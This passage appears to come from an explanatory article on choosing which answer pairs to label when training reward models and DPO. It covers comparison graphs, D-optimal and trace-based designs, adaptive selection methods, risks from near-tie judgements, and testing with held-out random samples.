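The same matrix applies when each essay has a separate score. Every essay then has its own feature, and x contains a 1 for one essay in the pair, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. How much the comparisons reveal depends on the *comparison graph*, a diagram in which each essay is a point and each compared pair is a line.

Shah and colleagues prove that, with d items and n comparisons, the worst-case total squared error is proportional to d²/n if judges compare every pair equally often. They prove the same rate for a star, in which one item meets each of the others, and for an *expander*, a sparse graph in which every group of items has many links to the rest. The error is at least proportional to d³/n for a path, a ring or two groups joined by a single pair.

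An examiner with twice as many essays therefore needs about twice as many comparisons to keep the same error per essay if the graph is good, and at least four times as many if the graph is a path. For example, we can invert the information matrix for 100 evenly matched essays and 10,000 comparisons.

| Pairs compared | Typical error of an essay's score |
|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | 0.14 |
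| One essay against each of the others | 0.20 |
| Two groups of 50, with every pair inside a group but only one pair between them | 0.52 |
| Each essay against its two neighbours in a ring | 0.58 |
| Each essay against its neighbours in a path | 0.81 |

When the comparisons form a path, the gap between the first and last essays is the sum of 99 estimated gaps between neighbors, and the errors in those gaps accumulate. When the essays fall into two groups, the scores within each group are precise, but the gap between the groups is not, because only about four of the 10,000 comparisons link them. An adaptive program that pairs winners only with winners similarly leaves few comparisons between winners and the other essays.

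Comparing every pair of 100 essays once takes 4,950 judgements, so Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse expander graph for smaller budgets. They also tested five graphs on Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers for each of three tasks. The workers compared the areas of circles, people's ages or distances between cities. The results generally agreed with the theory. The complete graph gave the smallest error, and the path graph gave the largest.

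The comparison graph of a typical preference dataset consists of thousands of disconnected pairs or small lists, so most answers have no path of comparisons between them. A reward model can still place these answers on a common scale because it scores them all using shared features. The developer therefore needs comparisons that cover every feature that matters, including combinations of features, rather than a path between every two answers.

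### Choosing pairs before any labels exist

Annotation companies often work in large batches, so a developer may have to choose every pair before seeing any labels. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose a method for this case. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers and treats the change in each answer's probability as its score.

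D-optimal design counts every feature equally, but some barely affect what the final model writes. Han and colleagues therefore minimise

trace(I Σ⁻¹)

where Σ is the average of x xᵀ over the chosen pairs, and I measures how much the answers that the model is likely to write vary in each feature. The trace adds up the errors in the weights, multiplied by their importance. Suppose there are two unrelated features, one nine times as important as the other. D-optimal design would divide the comparisons equally between them. The trace criterion divides them in proportion to the square roots of their importance, or three to one, which makes the total weighted error 20% smaller.

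Han and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under their assumptions, this trace divided by the number of labels determines, up to constant factors, how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. Their criterion omits p(1 − p), but they assume that scores are bounded, which limits its effect to a constant factor. The criterion also depends on the ideal weights. They substitute the starting model's weights and prove that this works well if the two are close.

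In practice, the method has four steps:

1. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, for example eight.
2. The program takes each answer's features from the model's internal representation of the text, and calculates the differences for every pair of answers to the same prompt.
3. It finds the weight for each pair that minimises the trace.
4. It draws pairs at random according to these weights and sends them to the judges.

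The clearest test used simulated preferences with 200 prompts, 16 answers to each and 12 features. With the method, the trained model's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than with Dope, which is based on D-optimal design, and 58% to 61% smaller than with a version of ActiveDPO that had to choose all its pairs at once. In other simulations, choosing pairs uniformly at random was less efficient than the method, especially with few labels. Drawing pairs in proportion to how often the starting model would write each answer was worse still, and in one simulation extra labels hardly improved its results. This rule is similar to what developers do when they sample two answers from a model and have judges compare them.

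The evidence from real text is weaker because the baselines were simple. In an experiment with film reviews, Han and colleagues chose 175 comparisons from a list of 1,000 and compared them with the first 175. In another, they chose two of eight answers and compared them with the first two. Their pairs gave higher sentiment scores for the same amount of drift from the starting model. The experiments didn't include Dope or ActiveDPO, so they show an advantage over arbitrary choice but not over other selection methods.

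Their largest experiment used Anthropic's HH conversation dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs. Models trained on the selected 50% or 60% of pairs beat models trained on the first 50% or 60%, as judged by GPT-4.1. A random subset of the same size would have been a fairer baseline, since the dataset's order may not be random. The starting model had also been trained to imitate the preferred answer from every pair, so the selection wasn't fully independent of the labels.

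### Updating the choice as labels arrive

If labels arrive in smaller batches, the developer can use each batch to choose the next. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts from the fact that a reward model often only has to rank two answers correctly. Suppose the model estimates the reward gap between one pair of answers as 3, give or take 2, and between another pair as 0.2, give or take 0.8. The first estimate is less precise, but it shows which answer is better. Another label is more likely to be useful on the second pair, where that is still unclear.

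Their simpler method gives each pair a priority:

priority = half-width of the confidence interval − size of the estimated gap

The two pairs have priorities of −1 and 0.6, so the program selects the second for comparison. It then refits the model, recalculates every priority and chooses again. A rule based only on the width would choose the first pair. *Uncertainty sampling*, another common rule, uses only the estimated gap and always chooses the pair with the smallest gap.

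Zhao and Jun prove that the difference can be large. Suppose d unrelated pairs all have a gap of 1, except one with a much smaller gap ε. The width-based rule divides its labels almost equally among the pairs and needs a number proportional to d/ε², ignoring logarithms. Their method stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200. The example is extreme because labelling one pair gives no information about the others, whereas a reward model learns from shared features.

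The test of the method used the HH dataset and a small language model, Gemma 2, whose internal features stayed fixed while only its final weights were trained. The program chose 50 pairs at a time, and the test was repeated 50 times. The method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved more slowly. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up by the end.

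D-optimal design may have fallen behind because it kept choosing comparisons to estimate the weights precisely, even where the signs of the gaps were already clear. This is more likely than Zhao and Jun's explanation that it ignored the labels, since their own formula for it does use them, though only to estimate p(1 − p).

They also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling, with eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher average scores to the answers picked by their method than to those picked with any other rule. The advantage over D-optimal design was among the smallest, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. A developer who already uses D-optimal design may therefore gain little by switching.

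In one simulation, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method, including random selection. The simulation had 60 easy pairs that differed in many features and 40 hard pairs that differed only slightly and in much the same way. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the hard pairs, so it gathered little information about the other features. However, the simulation used up to 20,000 labels for 100 pairs, while most preference datasets have one label per pair.

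Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, choose among newly written answers instead of existing pairs. After training a reward model, they describe their uncertainty about the weights in its last layer with a Laplace approximation. This is a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with a spread calculated from how sharply the training loss rises around them. Using only the last layer, which has about 512 weights, keeps the computation small.

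For each prompt, the program draws one random set of weights from this distribution and finds the answer with the highest score under those weights. It then chooses a rival for that answer using two rules. One favours strong rivals, and the other favours the rival whose chance of winning is most uncertain. A setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the first rule counts.

With 1,400 labels, the best of five settings (α = 0.5) reached a test accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 56.1% for randomly chosen pairs. The other four settings also beat random selection, by 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points. With 3,500 labels, the best setting (α = 1) reached 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for random selection.

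These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The first comparison averaged three runs but the second used only one, and the best setting differed between the two. Random selection did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests the baseline trained poorly. The reward model had only 70 million parameters, and another AI model supplied the labels. The experiment is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show how much a developer with human judges would save.

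Earlier results were mixed too. In the original 2017 work on RLHF, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Cercola and colleagues note that this made performance worse on some tasks. Across the experiments, selecting pairs works better on average than choosing them at random, but the gains are modest and depend on the method, and selecting only near ties is the riskiest approach.

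The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of pair. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that choose both at once, using an estimate of each judge's reliability. The developer should still limit how many labels each judge gives, so that the reward model doesn't learn the habits of a few reliable people.

### When near ties mislead

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even contest provides the most information, although judges are least consistent when contests are close. The model already accounts for this inconsistency, because it gives each side of an even contest a 50% chance of winning.

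The objection is stronger if judges also become careless. In Xing's model, halving a judge's attention to quality cuts the information to a quarter. A near tie then carries 0.06 instead of 0.25, less than the 0.09 from an attentive choice in a 90% contest. Judges who can't see a difference may also fall back on length or the order of the answers, and a program that selects near ties will collect more of these errors. AI judges, for example, are much more prone to order effects on hard pairs than on easy ones.

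The developer can reduce this risk by aiming for pairs in which the better answer should win about 70% of the time. For the same feature differences, such a pair carries 84% as much information as an evenly matched one, and judges have a real difference to notice.

Repeated labels on a subset of pairs show whether the reward model's predictions match judges' choices. The developer could take 100 pairs for which the model predicts a 70% chance of winning and collect three new labels on each from different judges. If the favoured answer wins about 70% of the new choices, the prediction holds for such pairs. If it wins only 60%, the choices imply a reward gap about half as large as predicted. The reward model may have overestimated the gaps, or the judges may have been inattentive. Experts can help tell which by checking a few pairs carefully. The new labels have to be separate from those used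 to train the model, because it may have fitted the errors in its training labels.

### Avoiding a bad start

Early in training, a reward model's predictions are too inaccurate to show which pairs are close. Uncertainty sampling may select an easy pair because the model scores it as a near tie, or never select a pair that the model gets wrong with high confidence. This is a likely reason for the method's slow start on the HH dataset.

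The usual remedy is to begin with pairs chosen without using the model's predictions, either at random or to cover the features evenly. In their simulation with 15 features, Zhao and Jun collected five labels per feature this way, 75 in all, before their more elaborate method began to adapt. The same rule would require 20,480 labels for a model with 4,096 features, more than many developers can afford, so they would have to reduce the number of features first. Han and colleagues, for example, reduced theirs to 128 for the HH dataset, which would bring the requirement down to 640 labels.

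Choosing some pairs at random remains useful after the start because it occasionally tests predictions to which the model assigns too much certainty. The developer can also compare the labels on these pairs with the model's predictions in each subject area to find where it is overconfident.

### Testing a model trained on selected pairs

The last objection is that reliability estimates computed from adaptively chosen data can't be trusted. In essay marking, adaptive pairing produced a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 even when the decisions were random. A reward model trained on adaptively chosen pairs has a similar problem, because errors in earlier labels influence which pairs the program chooses next, and standard formulas for confidence intervals assume they don't. Liu, Shi and Sun describe valid inference from adaptive data with varied judges as a largely open problem.

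Zhao and Jun's more elaborate method deals with this by collecting labels twice. The program first chooses pairs adaptively until it has determined the sign of every gap. It then asks for new labels on all the pairs it chose in this main stage and fits the final model to the new labels alone. Errors in the new labels could not have influenced the choice of pairs, so the usual confidence intervals are valid again. Discarding the first set of labels roughly doubles the work. Their simpler method omits this step, so it lacks the guarantee.

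For most developers, a held-out random sample is a cheaper check. Before choosing which comparisons to ask for, the developer sets aside random prompts like those the reward model will be used on. Judges compare random pairs of answers to these prompts, and the developer never uses the resulting labels for training or selection. The sample gives a fair estimate of the reward model's accuracy on such pairs, however the developer chose the training data.

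Holding out some of the selected pairs for testing would not work as well. If the program chose pairs in which the better answer wins 60% of the time, even a perfect reward model would match only 60% of the labels. The result would also depend on the selection rule, so the developer couldn't use it to compare two rules.

The random sample has to be fairly large. If a reward model is right about 75% of the time, 300 pairs give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for its accuracy, and 1,000 pairs give 1.4. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 10% of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of that difference is about one point. Many of the gains from active selection are only a few points, so a small test could easily miss them.

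A developer who chooses every pair at random can use cross-validation instead of a separate test set, training on most of the data, testing on the rest and repeating until every pair has been used for testing. Active selection requires spending some of the budget on random pairs for testing. Suppose the budget covers 900 pairs, 300 of them random, and each selected label is worth 1.5 random ones. If the developer adds the random pairs to the training data after testing, the total is worth 300 + 600 × 1.5, or 1,200 random labels. The gain over random choice falls from 50% to 33%, before counting any repeated labels.
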